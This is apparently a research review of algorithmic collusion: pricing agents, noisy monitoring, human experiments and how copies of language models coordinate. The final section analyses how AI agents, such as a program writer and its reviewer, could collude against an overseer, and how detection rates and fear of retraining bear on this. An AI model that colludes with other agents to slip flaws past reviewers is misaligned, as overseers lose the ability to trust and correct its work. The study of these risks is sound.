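Agents can also differ in how they learn. Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in pairs and then matched them with LLM sellers. The Q-learner had stopped learning in ten runs and continued learning in another ten, and prices did not settle within 1,000 rounds in any of them. The lower price in the last round was 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above it when the Q-learner continued. The LLM sellers held their prices steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learners kept jumping between prices, and the LLM sellers eventually cut theirs.

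This doesn't prove that the two methods are incompatible, because the Q-learners were also playing with a partner they hadn't trained with, which sharply reduces collusion even between two Q-learners. They may have been poorly trained as well. Under the paper's exploration schedule, each would have tried a random price only about 250 times, compared with about 250,000 times in the 2020 pricing experiment.

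Douglas and colleagues found that a smaller difference between agents can matter too. Their agents were bandit learners that chose the price with the highest average profit so far, after adding a bonus for prices they had rarely tried. Two such agents always collude if they are identical, so the researchers gave them bonuses of different sizes but kept their payoffs the same. Of 73,000 games with randomly drawn payoffs and bonuses, 41.3% ended in collusion.

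Letting one agent start up to 99 rounds before the other had a similar effect, with 37.7% of 71,000 games ending in collusion. The length of the head start made little difference. In both sets of games, small changes in the settings could switch the outcome between collusion and competition, and the researchers found no simple rule for predicting which would occur.

People don't cooperate by making the same choices at the same time, so they have no close equivalent of this barrier. But they have trouble with partners who follow an unfamiliar rule, as Werner's participants did when a win-stay lose-shift algorithm joined two of them in a market.

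### A larger model and a smaller one

Differences in capability had little effect on prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired their 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version, prices rose 21% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for two copies of the larger model. The unequal pair took 458 rounds to settle, while the equal pair took 195. The researchers didn't test two copies of the smaller model, so it is unclear whether the difference in size or the smaller model itself caused the delay.

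They describe the larger model as the leader. In the run they examined, it changed its price 48 times in the first 344 rounds, while the smaller model made 83 changes and gradually moved its price towards the larger model's. The smaller model charged more on average during those rounds, 1.89 compared with 1.82, so the larger one led by keeping its price steadier rather than by pulling prices up. Later the larger model charged about 1.75 and the smaller about 1.80, which by the demand formula gave the larger model about 15% more profit.

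A person might have objected to that division, and LLM agents could have picked up similar ideas of fairness from the human writing in their training data. So far, the evidence for this is thin. One LLM seller facing a Q-learner wrote that it wanted long-term profits for both sellers, although its prompt was to maximise only its own. But the larger model kept its advantage over the smaller one, and the better-informed seller exploited its rival's fixed price. A clearer test would be to give LLM sellers unequal costs and see whether they settle on equal prices, as most of the human pairs who could chat did, or on equal profits.

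## Noisy observation and changing conditions

In most of the games so far, players could see exactly what the others had done. Real sellers often see only a market price or their own sales, both of which depend partly on chance. If sales fall, a rival may have secretly cut its price, or fewer people may have gone shopping that week. A seller that treats every bad week as cheating will punish innocent rivals, but one that excuses every bad week lets rivals cheat safely.

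### When bad luck looks like cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled how firms could collude without seeing each other's output. Firms choose how much to produce and see only the resulting price, which also moves with random changes in demand. They keep output low as long as the price stays above a trigger price. When it falls below that level, they all produce at the competitive level for a fixed number of rounds and then return to low output. This price war must be long enough that the risk of starting one deters firms from secretly producing more.

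A prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can lower payoffs. Two players each earn 40 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 50. The game continues after each round with probability 0.9. The players can't see each other's moves and learn their payoffs only when the game ends, but after each round they both see a good or bad signal. The signal is bad half the time if one player defects, and with probability q, the false alarm rate, if both cooperate. After a bad signal, both defect for T rounds and then cooperate again.

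Let W be the amount by which this arrangement beats permanent defection. Cooperation earns an extra 15 per round until a false alarm interrupts it, which gives:

W = 15/(0.1 + 0.9q(1 − 0.9^T))

Defecting once gains 10 but raises the chance of punishment from q to 0.5. Cooperation therefore holds if:

10 ≤ 0.9 × (0.5 − q) × (1 − 0.9^T) × W

| False alarm rate | Shortest punishment that deters defection | Average payoff per round |
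| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2 rounds | 40.0 |
| 10% | 3 rounds | 37.1 |
| 20% | 6 rounds | 33.1 |
| 30% | none | 25.0 |

When false alarms are more common, punishments must last longer to deter defection, and innocent players are punished more often. At a false alarm rate of 30%, even permanent punishment is not enough, because a defector gains 10 and loses only 7.3 on average. The loss is this small because false alarms have already reduced the value of cooperating.

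Nobody cheats in Green and Porter's equilibrium, so after a low price every firm can infer that demand was to blame. They start a price war anyway, because firms would begin to overproduce if they expected low prices to go unpunished. Green and Porter give an example in which a ten-week price war breaks out about once a year, roughly in line with estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. In this model price wars sustain collusion, whereas economists had usually taken them as a sign that it was failing.

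The railway evidence fits the model only partly. *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) reports that a later study by Ellison found that the price wars were too weak to deter cheating, and that some firms did secretly cut prices. Green and Porter also doubted that firms would arrive at such a complex arrangement without an explicit agreement, though they accepted it was logically possible.

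### How people respond to noisy signals

Aoyagi and Fréchette had 240 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.9. In the noisy versions, neither player saw the other's move. Instead, both saw a number that varied randomly around an average of 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had. The table scores payoffs from 0 for constant mutual defection to 1 for constant mutual cooperation. The middle column gives the best score that self-interested players could sustain if both followed the same strategy.

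| Standard deviation of the noise | Best score in theory | Students' score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14.1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal at all | 0 | 0.27 |

Noise reduced cooperation, but in the noisier games people did much better than the theory allows. Some of their cooperation evidently didn't depend on the threat of punishment, because students who met a new partner every round still scored 0.42. With experience, scores rose in the first three rows and fell in the other two.

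### Accidental defections

Noise can also affect the moves themselves. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 384 people in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. The partner saw the reversed move but couldn't tell whether the player had intended it. The table covers the games in which cooperation was most valuable, where a player who cooperated gave up 2 points and the partner gained 8.

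| Chance of an accidental switch | Cooperative choices | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Went back to cooperating after punishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

With a 1-in-8 error rate, two players using grim trigger would get through eight rounds without an error only 12% of the time. Most cooperative players instead waited for two or three defections before retaliating, and many later returned to cooperation. In a survey afterwards, many said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign of win-stay lose-shift, the strategy Q-learning agents often learn, although it was an equilibrium at the 1-in-8 error rate when cooperation was most valuable. FORRT's replication atlas lists one attempt to repeat their study, *Slow to Anger and Fast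 to Forgive*, which succeeded.

If a player with this kind of patience retaliates only after two defections in a row, a partner can defect every other round and rarely be punished. One of the most popular strategies had this weakness. A stricter strategy, which permanently stops cooperating after two consecutive rounds each containing a defection, was an equilibrium when cooperation was most valuable.

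When each player receives a separate noisy signal, players can also disagree about whether anything went wrong. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) found that people kept cooperating even then. Their strategies were more complex than those of people who could see each other's moves and, again, more lenient.

### Information that makes cooperation harder

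Whether people cooperate more when they can see more depends on what they see. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) combined 71 studies of public-goods games with 18 studies of laboratory markets. In a public-goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits the whole group. The groups in both kinds of study had more than two members, who could not communicate with each other and played for a limited number of rounds.

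When players in public-goods games could see what each member of the group had earned, they contributed about 12 percentage points less of their money. Sellers in the markets also colluded less, by between 0.4 and 0.8 on the index of collusion. Seeing each member's choices raised contributions by about 6 points and seemed to increase collusion in markets. Fiala and Suetens consider the results on choices less robust, because the market estimates changed when they left out studies designed to test the effect of information.

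One likely reason is that people imitate the highest earner, who is usually the least cooperative member of the group. Information about earnings had no significant effect in the first round, before anyone had earnings to compare, which is consistent with this explanation. A Q-learning agent that learns only from its own profit can't imitate the highest earner.

### Q-learning agents with random demand

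In one version of their 2020 pricing experiment, Calvano and colleagues let demand vary at random between three levels. The agents set prices without knowing the current level. Their average profit gain fell from 85% to 80% with smaller shocks and to 70% with larger ones. Q-learning agents also reach prices above the competitive level when their costs fluctuate at random.

But the agents in the pricing experiment could still see each other's prices, so they could tell a price cut from weak demand. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two agents instead chose how much to produce and, as in Green and Porter's model, saw only the last price. If both produced 75 units, which maximises their joint profit, the price was 160 when demand was high and 140 when it was low. But the price was also 140 if one of them produced 95 when demand was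 high. An agent that saw 140 therefore couldn't tell whether its rival had cheated.

| Average profit gain | Fixed demand | Smaller shocks | Larger shocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents saw both outputs | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Agents saw only the price | 90% | 76% | 72% |

With fixed demand, an agent can work out its rival's output from the price, so the agents lost nothing by seeing only the price. They did slightly better, perhaps because they had only 555 estimates to learn instead of 3,375. After allowing for this improvement and for the direct effect of random demand, Calvano and colleagues estimate the loss from hiding outputs at about 9 percentage points with smaller shocks and 17 with larger ones. The second figure is less certain because the agents facing larger shocks also had more outputs to choose from.

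The learned strategies resemble Green and Porter's, in that price wars follow both cheating and bad luck. The agents remembered only one round, so they couldn't count how long a price war had lasted. Instead, the lower the last price, the more they produced. As the price recovered, they punished less, until both agents returned to their old output.

When shocks were larger, the agents on average reacted only to large price falls. This is an average over many pairs, so individual agents may have been less tolerant. People also became more lenient under noise, but they did so by counting defections over several rounds.

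Green and Porter thought firms would probably need an explicit agreement to collude this way, but these agents managed something similar without communicating. The stability of their arrangement is less clear, because Calvano and colleagues tested it with forced deviations, which can miss more elaborate ways to cheat.

Deep-learning agents can also learn to punish rivals whose moves they can't see, as the generating companies did in two versions of the electricity market. LLM agents may depend more on seeing prices directly, because Keppo and colleagues removed most of the price increase by hiding one seller's prices from the other.

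### Does averaging protect the agents?

Q-learning agents remain sensitive to noise even after hundreds of thousands of rounds, because each update shrinks the weight of older experience. With the learning rate of 0.15 used in these experiments, an estimate filters out random variation about as well as a simple average of the last 12 observations. A learning rate of 0.05 would be equivalent to averaging about 39, but the agent would then take longer to respond to a change in its rival's behavior. Long training still matters. The published version of the study, *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), makes the result conditional on the agents having enough time to complete their learning.

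Averaging also can't solve Green and Porter's problem. An agent can learn from averages what low output usually earns, but not whether today's low price came from weak demand or from a rival secretly raising its output. Firms that knew everything about the market except each other's output would have the same difficulty.

A rough comparison does not suggest that the agents cope with noise better than people do. In Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment, one defection lowered the signal by 2, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1.4, or 0.7 times the effect of a defection. If an agent defects by raising output from 75 to 100, the price falls by 25. The demand shocks had a standard deviation of 10 in the first version and about 35 in the second, or 0.4 and about 1.4 times the effect of a defection.

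| | Noise relative to the effect of a defection | Score without noise | Score with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| People | 2.8 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Agents | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Agents | 1.4 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The agents lost about as much as people did, at somewhat lower levels of noise. The games are too different to rank agents against people, especially since people had only two moves to choose from and some of them cooperated even without a lasting relationship.

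### Partners that explore and change

Agents also create noise for each other while they learn. Under the exploration schedule in both of Calvano and colleagues' experiments, each agent still picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds. It takes about 520,000 rounds for this to fall to one in eight, the highest error rate that Fudenberg and colleagues imposed on people. Until then, each agent is learning from a more erratic partner than any of those people had. This noise fades, and the trained agents then follow fixed rules, whereas people go on making mistakes.

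Q-learning can find the best plan if it explores enough and the environment follows stable rules. But when two agents learn together, each is part of the other's environment, so the rules change for one whenever the other revises its strategy. An agent's estimates may therefore reflect how its rival used to behave. Calvano and colleagues point out that there is no general guarantee that such agents will settle down, or that they will have learned the best plan if they do. In the imperfect-monitoring simulations, however, they always settled.

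Changes in the market can be harder for agents to handle than random demand. In another version of the pricing experiment, a firm entered and left at random, staying for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 rounds. The profit gain fell below 60%, and fewer than 10% of sessions ended with the agents playing best responses at the prices they charged. Punishments were mild, and price cuts were often profitable. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty and to the larger number of situations the agents had to learn. But when high or low demand tended to persist from one round to the next, agents that saw only the price still achieved a profit gain of about 86%.

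### What training can and cannot prepare agents for

Training can teach an agent how often prices fall by chance, and so how severely to react to a low price. This removes uncertainty about the distribution of shocks, as long as the distribution stays the same. The people in these experiments didn't have to learn the distribution, because the researchers told them how the noise worked before they started.

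Training can't do the same for conditions it never included. Suppose demand in the imperfect-monitoring experiment fell permanently to 250 after the researchers froze the agents' strategies. If both agents still produced 75, the price would be 100. In training, a price that low appeared only when they produced at least 190 units in total, so each would probably react as if the other had cheated and produce more. If both went above 85, the price would drop below 80, the lowest in their tables, and their strategies would no longer specify what to do. Calvano and colleagues did not run this test, but the problem follows from how they built the agents.

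A person who heard that demand had collapsed could revise their idea of a normal price at once, and an LLM agent could do the same if the news reached its context. Each would still have to guess whether the other players had heard the news and drawn the same conclusion. A designer could prepare a Q-learning agent for low demand by including it in training, but only if they anticipated it. Unfamiliar rivals pose a similar problem, since an agent trained against one rival may never have seen how another behaves.

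## Coordinating with a copy and with a stranger

An agent can more easily predict an unfamiliar partner that resembles it. Two copies of a language model have no shared history when they first play, but they had the same training, so an option that stands out to one will probably stand out to the other. Each copy can therefore predict the other's choice from its own inclination. This method is much less reliable with a partner from another developer, and even copies can use it only for some kinds of coordination.

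### Consulting one's own inclination

Suppose a model that has to name a number says 42 in 80% of cases, 7 in 10% and 50 in 10%. Two copies that answer independently both say 42 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and matches on 7 or 50 raise the chance of a match to 0.66. If each copy instead works out what it would most probably say and gives that answer, they always match on 42.

Suppose this model is paired with a different one that answers 7 in 80% of cases and 42 and 50 in 10% each. Independently sampled answers from the two models match 17% of the time. If each model gives its most probable answer, a method that always produces a match between copies, these two never match.

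Coordination between copies also depends on both seeing the same prompt. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows that two users who run the same deterministic program on the same input get the best possible result when they need to match and the worst possible when they need to differ. Copies with different instructions or roles have less reason to expect the same answer from each other.

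### How people find focal points

People have no copies of themselves, yet they often match. Drawing on the experiments of Mehta and colleagues, Ballestero and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen:

- **Primary salience.** Both players happen to favor the same option and would have chosen it without any reward for matching.
- **Secondary salience.** Each player chooses what they expect the other to favor.
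- **Schelling salience.** Each player looks for an option that is uniquely suited to matching, whether or not anyone favors it. Someone who never visits the Eiffel Tower can still choose it as the place to meet in Paris.

Economists disagree about the reasoning behind this. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested two theories in *Explaining Focal Points*. In cognitive hierarchy theory, each player guesses the other's first, unreflective inclination and responds to it. In team reasoning, each player asks what the two of them should do and then does their own part. One of their two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

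*Focal Points Revisited* (2017) still treated the question as open and tested a simpler idea, that each player responds as if the other were choosing at random. That idea can't explain why players match when all the options have the same payoff, because every option is then equally good against a random partner.

### Language models on questions written for people

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues used in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 from each city. The table shows the normalized coordination index, where 1 is chance, for people and for the largest models in two families.

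| | Pick an answer | Guess the partner's pick | Coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam: people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam: Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam: Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham: people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham: Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham: Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

The models scored far higher than people when asked only to "pick", but people gained more from trying to coordinate. Changing the instruction from "pick" to "coordinate" raised people's scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, but raised no model family's score by more than 0.29. Most of the models' success came from their similarity to each other rather than from trying to coordinate.

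Aharon and colleagues compared people with seven models from three families. People clearly did better in Nottingham, although the Llama models alone had done better than people. Mixing families probably explains this, since the researchers found that using models from one family raised scores substantially.

The models did worst where the obvious answer depended on culture. One Nottingham question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Most people who were trying to match chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the models were told in the prompt that they and their partners were from Nottingham, nearly all chose Saturday night, and their score rose to 4.74 out of 5.

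That prompt didn't help with a choice between Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people chose Florida, but the models tended to take whichever option came first. A different prompt recommending the option most unlike the others led them to Ontario, the only one outside the United States. They then scored 2.86, close to people's 2.88. But a model that says Ontario won't match a person who says Florida, so similar scores don't mean that models and people can coordinate with each other.

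Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two open-weight OpenAI models and found that more reasoning didn't clearly help either. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

### Copies, different models and people

Ballestero and colleagues more directly tested the effect of being a copy. They asked 16 models and 301 people 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a color. One group of people simply answered, another earned a bonus for matching a partner, and a third earned a bonus for differing. The models received equivalent instructions. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

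| | No reward for either | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two copies | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Different language models matched more often than people did, so they have something in common even when they are not copies. Copies matched about 20 percentage points more often than different models.

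Similarity accounts for much of the copies' success, but some of it came from thinking about the partner. Models chose the number 1 in 5.8% of answers when they only had to name a number and in 78.8% when they needed to match. It is uncertain how much trying to match raised agreement between copies, because the prompts asked models to think thoroughly only when there was a reward. With that instruction added to the version without a reward, copies agreed 45% of the time, which suggests that trying to match raised agreement by about 27 percentage points instead of 14.

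The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with its copies 89% of the time when it simply answered but only 79% when it tried to match them. Gemma 3 27B agreed with its copies 92% or 93% of the time in all three versions of the task, including the one that rewarded different answers.

### When copies need to differ

Similarity makes coordination harder when players need to do different things, as it did for Ezaki and colleagues' commuters. Ballestero and colleagues give the example of two employers who use AI to screen the same applicants. If both systems concentrate on CVs, they make the same mistakes. In their model, the share of highly productive people each employer hires rises from 69% to 73% if one system concentrates on recommendation letters instead.

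Even ideal reasoning can't guarantee that two identical players will choose different actions. If each independently chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. To do better, they need something that tells them apart. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of two driverless Waymo cars that hesitate at a narrow passage because each is trying to let the other through.

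With many options, copies could avoid each other by choosing at random, but they do this badly. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies chose the same answer 27% of the time when they should have differed, although they usually wrote in their reasoning that they needed an unusual answer. The rate fell to 12% when each copy first listed up to 100 answers and then chose one at random. Making the models' output more random also helped, but it made it harder for copies to match when they needed to.

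Visible differences between the players can solve the problem. Aharon and colleagues tested a game in which two players occupy different squares on a board and divide numbered discs. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value; if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The larger OpenAI model, playing against recorded human choices, did about as well as a scripted player that gave every disc to whoever was nearer. Distance distinguished the two players, so neither had to guess who should give way.

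### Playing a known copy

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that their partners were running the same model. They ran about 53,000 one-round games with no messages. Two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, were commercial, and the others were open-weight with at most 14 billion parameters.

The scores run from −1 for the worst joint payoff to 1 for the best. A score of 0 means the players earned what they would in the worst symmetric equilibrium. Suppose two players both want to match, but matching on A pays the first player 3 and the second 2, and matching on B pays the reverse. If they fail to match, neither gets anything. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each picks their own favorite 60% of the time and earns 1.2 on average, for a score of 0. If they always match, they earn 5 between them and score 1. If each always picks their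 own favorite, they never match and score −1.

Copies can easily make this last mistake, because the same rule, "take the option that gives me the higher payoff", leads the two players to different options. Gemma 4 e4B, a small Google model, scored −0.88 in games of this type.

Gemini scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four, including ordinary matching games and games in which the players had to choose different actions. Several open-weight models did reasonably well at matching but scored below −0.5 when they had to differ, which means that both copies usually chose the same action. Scores did not clearly decline as the number of actions grew from two to ten.

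The two copies of GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in choosing different actions, which identical players with identical information can't reliably do. The most likely explanation is that the researchers queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts included those names, the copies could have used them to choose differently. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the open-weight models' failures to the lack of any such cue, but their description of the experiment suggests that one may have been available. Those models may have failed to use it.

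The games also included prisoner's dilemmas, where knowing that one's partner is a copy could matter in another way. Suppose each player gets 40 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. An agent that is certain its copy will make the same choice can expect either 40 or 25, so it should cooperate. Game theorists call this reasoning superrationality. The standard objection is that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, and each gets more by defecting whatever the other does.

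GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in prisoner's dilemmas and two other types of game, and most open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the dilemmas. The models cooperated to some extent, but Sinishaw and colleagues report no comparison with models that didn't know they were playing copies. The models may have cooperated for reasons other than this knowledge, such as a general tendency to cooperate picked up in training.

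### Teams of copies

Sinishaw and colleagues also divided four to six copies into two teams. They ran these games only on the 11 open-weight models, because each game required a separate call for every player, which would have cost too much with the commercial systems.

With two actions to choose from, eight of the 11 models scored below 0 in the team version of the matching game, and the best score was 0.13. All 11 scored above 0 in games where each team needed enough members to choose a particular action, perhaps because one wrong choice didn't always spoil the result. With three actions, nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every type of game.

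The researchers think that players found it harder to predict how their teammates would split among the actions. Three players can split between two actions in four ways and among three actions in ten ways. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it separately, and each team game was played only eight or nine times.

These results suggest that small models can't make good use of their similarity even in groups of four to six, but the results can't show whether the strongest models could.

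### A signal that can mean two things

Hayler and colleagues studied agents that have to coordinate with an independently developed partner the first time they meet. One of their tests was a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to guess which it is. They share all gains and losses. Alice moves first and has three kinds of action:

- She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, both of which are free.
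- She can remove the wall for 5 points, so that Bob sees the animal.
- She can end the game for a payoff of 1.

Bob then either guesses, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess, for 0.5.

If both know that "on" means cat, they can earn 10 every time. The opposite code works equally well, and the rules don't favor either one. Removing the wall earns 5 with any sensible partner. If Bob always guesses and reads the light correctly with probability q, a signal earns 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10, on average. This is more than 5 only if q is above 0.75. With a stranger who is equally likely to use either code, q is 0.5, so Alice should remove the wall.

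Agents that train together have little reason to learn this. In self-play, an agent trains with the partner it will later play with, or with a copy of itself. Suppose Alice happens to turn on the light for a cat a few times, and Bob happens to guess cat. Both receive 10 and become more likely to repeat what they did. Another pair might learn the opposite code. Each pair does perfectly on its own, but in cross-play, when a researcher matches agents from different pairs, those with opposite codes lose 10 every time. Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents had a similar problem with partners they hadn't trained with.

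A 2020 method called Other-Play addressed this by training agents to ignore differences that exist only in labeling. In Cat and Dog, the method randomly swaps the two animals for one of the players during training. Either code then fails half the time and earns 0 on average, while removing the wall still earns 5, so the agent learns to remove the wall.

### Language models in Cat and Dog

Hayler and colleagues first asked five language models to write complete programs for playing both roles. They told the models that the programs would play with independently written ones and to aim for a high score in those games. The table shows average scores when each program played with itself, with another program by the same model, and with programs by other models.

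| Model | With itself | Same model, another program | Other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

Every model would have scored better with other models' programs if it had removed the wall. Even programs written by the same model could fail to coordinate with each other, though the middle column is uncertain because it comes from only three pairs of programs per model.

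The models usually had a reason for their choice of code. Some put each pair of labels in order and matched cat with "on," while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which matches cat with "off." Both arguments sound reasonable, but Alice and Bob have to choose the same one.

The same problem arose when models played the game directly, one move at a time. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and reasoned that neither code was better, but still used the light to mean cat. GPT-5.2 played Bob and treated the light as a warning that meant dog.

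GPT-5.2 often avoided this risk when it played Alice, removing the wall in about 75% of cases. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light, whichever animal it saw. Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on, so his guess is right half the time and the pair earns 0 on average.

Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, changed in the same direction. When they saw a dog, they had removed the wall more than 95% of the time, and this fell to about 50% when they knew they were playing a copy.

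Newer models vary widely even when they aren't told that their partner is a copy. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall 6% to 11% of the time, depending on its reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at low effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort. In a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice. Stronger models and longer reasoning therefore don't reliably lead to the safe choice.

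### Matching a word and agreeing on a meaning

Copies do very well on Ballestero and colleagues' matching questions but badly in Cat and Dog. The main difference is what they have to agree on. Two copies asked to name the same city see the same question and need only one answer in common. The same is true of the copies in Tan and colleagues' experiment, which had to guess the same page title on a shared wiki.

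A signal requires more, because Alice must use the light differently for a cat and a dog, and Bob must interpret it the same way without seeing the animal. The two players see different prompts, and each copy playing Alice sees only one animal. A copy that sees a cat may naturally turn the light on to mean cat, and a copy that sees a dog may do the same to mean dog. Each choice makes sense separately, but together they leave the light on for both animals. This would explain GPT-5.2's behavior, although Hayler and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly.

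The games also differ in how a player can use the knowledge that its partner is a copy. Ballestero and colleagues found that telling models this raised agreement by only 1.7 points when they needed to match and lowered it by 2.0 points when they needed to differ. A player that has to name a city has no safe alternative, and the most obvious city is usually the best choice whether its partner is a copy or another model. In Cat and Dog, a player that becomes more confident in its partner has a reason to stop removing the wall. That confidence helps only if the copies share a code, and GPT-5.2's copies did not.

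Strangers can agree on a meaning if the labels make one code the obvious choice. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal which one by playing A or C. A third move, B, guarantees 8 points if the second player responds sensibly. In one version, either code could earn 10 points. Programs written by different models averaged 9.5, because most of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. Methods such as Other-Play don't use this natural order and earn only 8.

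The same labels were a disadvantage in a version where only the reverse code, A for 2 and C for 1, could always earn 10. Some programs used the reverse code and others followed the natural order, so the average score between different models fell to 6.5. The models had a similar problem with two levers, where one had a slightly higher payoff and the other had a big red arrow pointing to it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the one with the higher payoff.

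### Replacing a shared past

Independent developers could make up for their agents' lack of shared training by giving them a common rule. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short instruction telling agents to avoid any signaling code or division of roles that they could replace with an equally good one. With this instruction in their prompts, all 16 combinations of four models as Alice and Bob earned 5 in every game of Cat and Dog.

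The instruction worked less well when the players needed to take different roles. In a game where two players had to cross a fragile bridge one at a time, Grok 4.1 Fast failed 14% of the time without the instruction and 30% with it. Each player often waited for the other to go first.

It also stopped agents from learning a code from experience. Hayler and colleagues tested a ten-round version of Cat and Dog with colored levers instead of animals. Playing safe every round earns 50 points. If the players guess in the first round instead, they can learn the code and use it for the other nine, earning 100 points if the first guess was right and 80 (−10 + 90) if it was wrong.

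Without the instruction, pairs of Grok agents averaged 96 points and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents averaged 83. With it, both averaged 50, because they kept choosing the safe option and never established a code.

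## What coordinating against an overseer would require

In Hayler and colleagues' games, each player knew it had a partner, and both earned points for coordinating. AI agents under an overseer may have neither advantage. Suppose one agent writes a program and another reviews it before a company uses it. If the reviewer approves a flawed program, neither agent earns a reward for the flaw, and the two may never work together again.

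### From a market to an overseer

Collusion in markets is easier to sustain when a few firms meet repeatedly, can see what the others do, have a lot to gain, and face little threat from newcomers, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026). The firms must also be able to detect and punish cheating, and outside monitoring must be weak. Agents under an overseer don't automatically meet these conditions.

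| | Sellers in a market | Agents under an overseer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meetings | Same rivals, round after round | Perhaps a single task |
| Reward for colluding | Higher profit every round | Often none |
| View of the others' actions | Prices are often public | Depends on shared files and logs |
| Common aim | A high price suits every seller | May not exist |
| If caught | Fines, but the firm usually survives | Retraining or replacement |

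Agents that meet only once can't threaten each other with future punishment. Agents that get no reward for colluding can't learn to do it the way Q-learning agents learn to set high prices, through thousands of profitable rounds.

But collusion against an overseer can also be easier than collusion in a market. Sellers are tempted to undercut one another, whereas two agents that both want a flawed program approved have no reason to betray each other. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, count this as collusion too and describe such agents as jointly misaligned. The agents face a matching game instead of a prisoner's dilemma, so their cooperation doesn't depend on patience. They only have to settle on the same action, which copies of a model often do well.

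If the agents do meet repeatedly and are tempted to cheat each other, the risk of retraining has the same effect as impatience. Suppose the overseer catches a colluding pair with probability d each round, and retraining then returns both agents to honest work for good. The patience condition becomes:

δ(1 − d) ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

With a discount factor of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.40, as in Werner's two-firm market, collusion remains possible until d exceeds 0.58. Occasional checks would therefore not be enough to deter collusion if retraining took away only the agents' future gains from it. If the agents also valued avoiding retraining for its own sake, a lower rate of detection would be enough.

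### What counts as collusion

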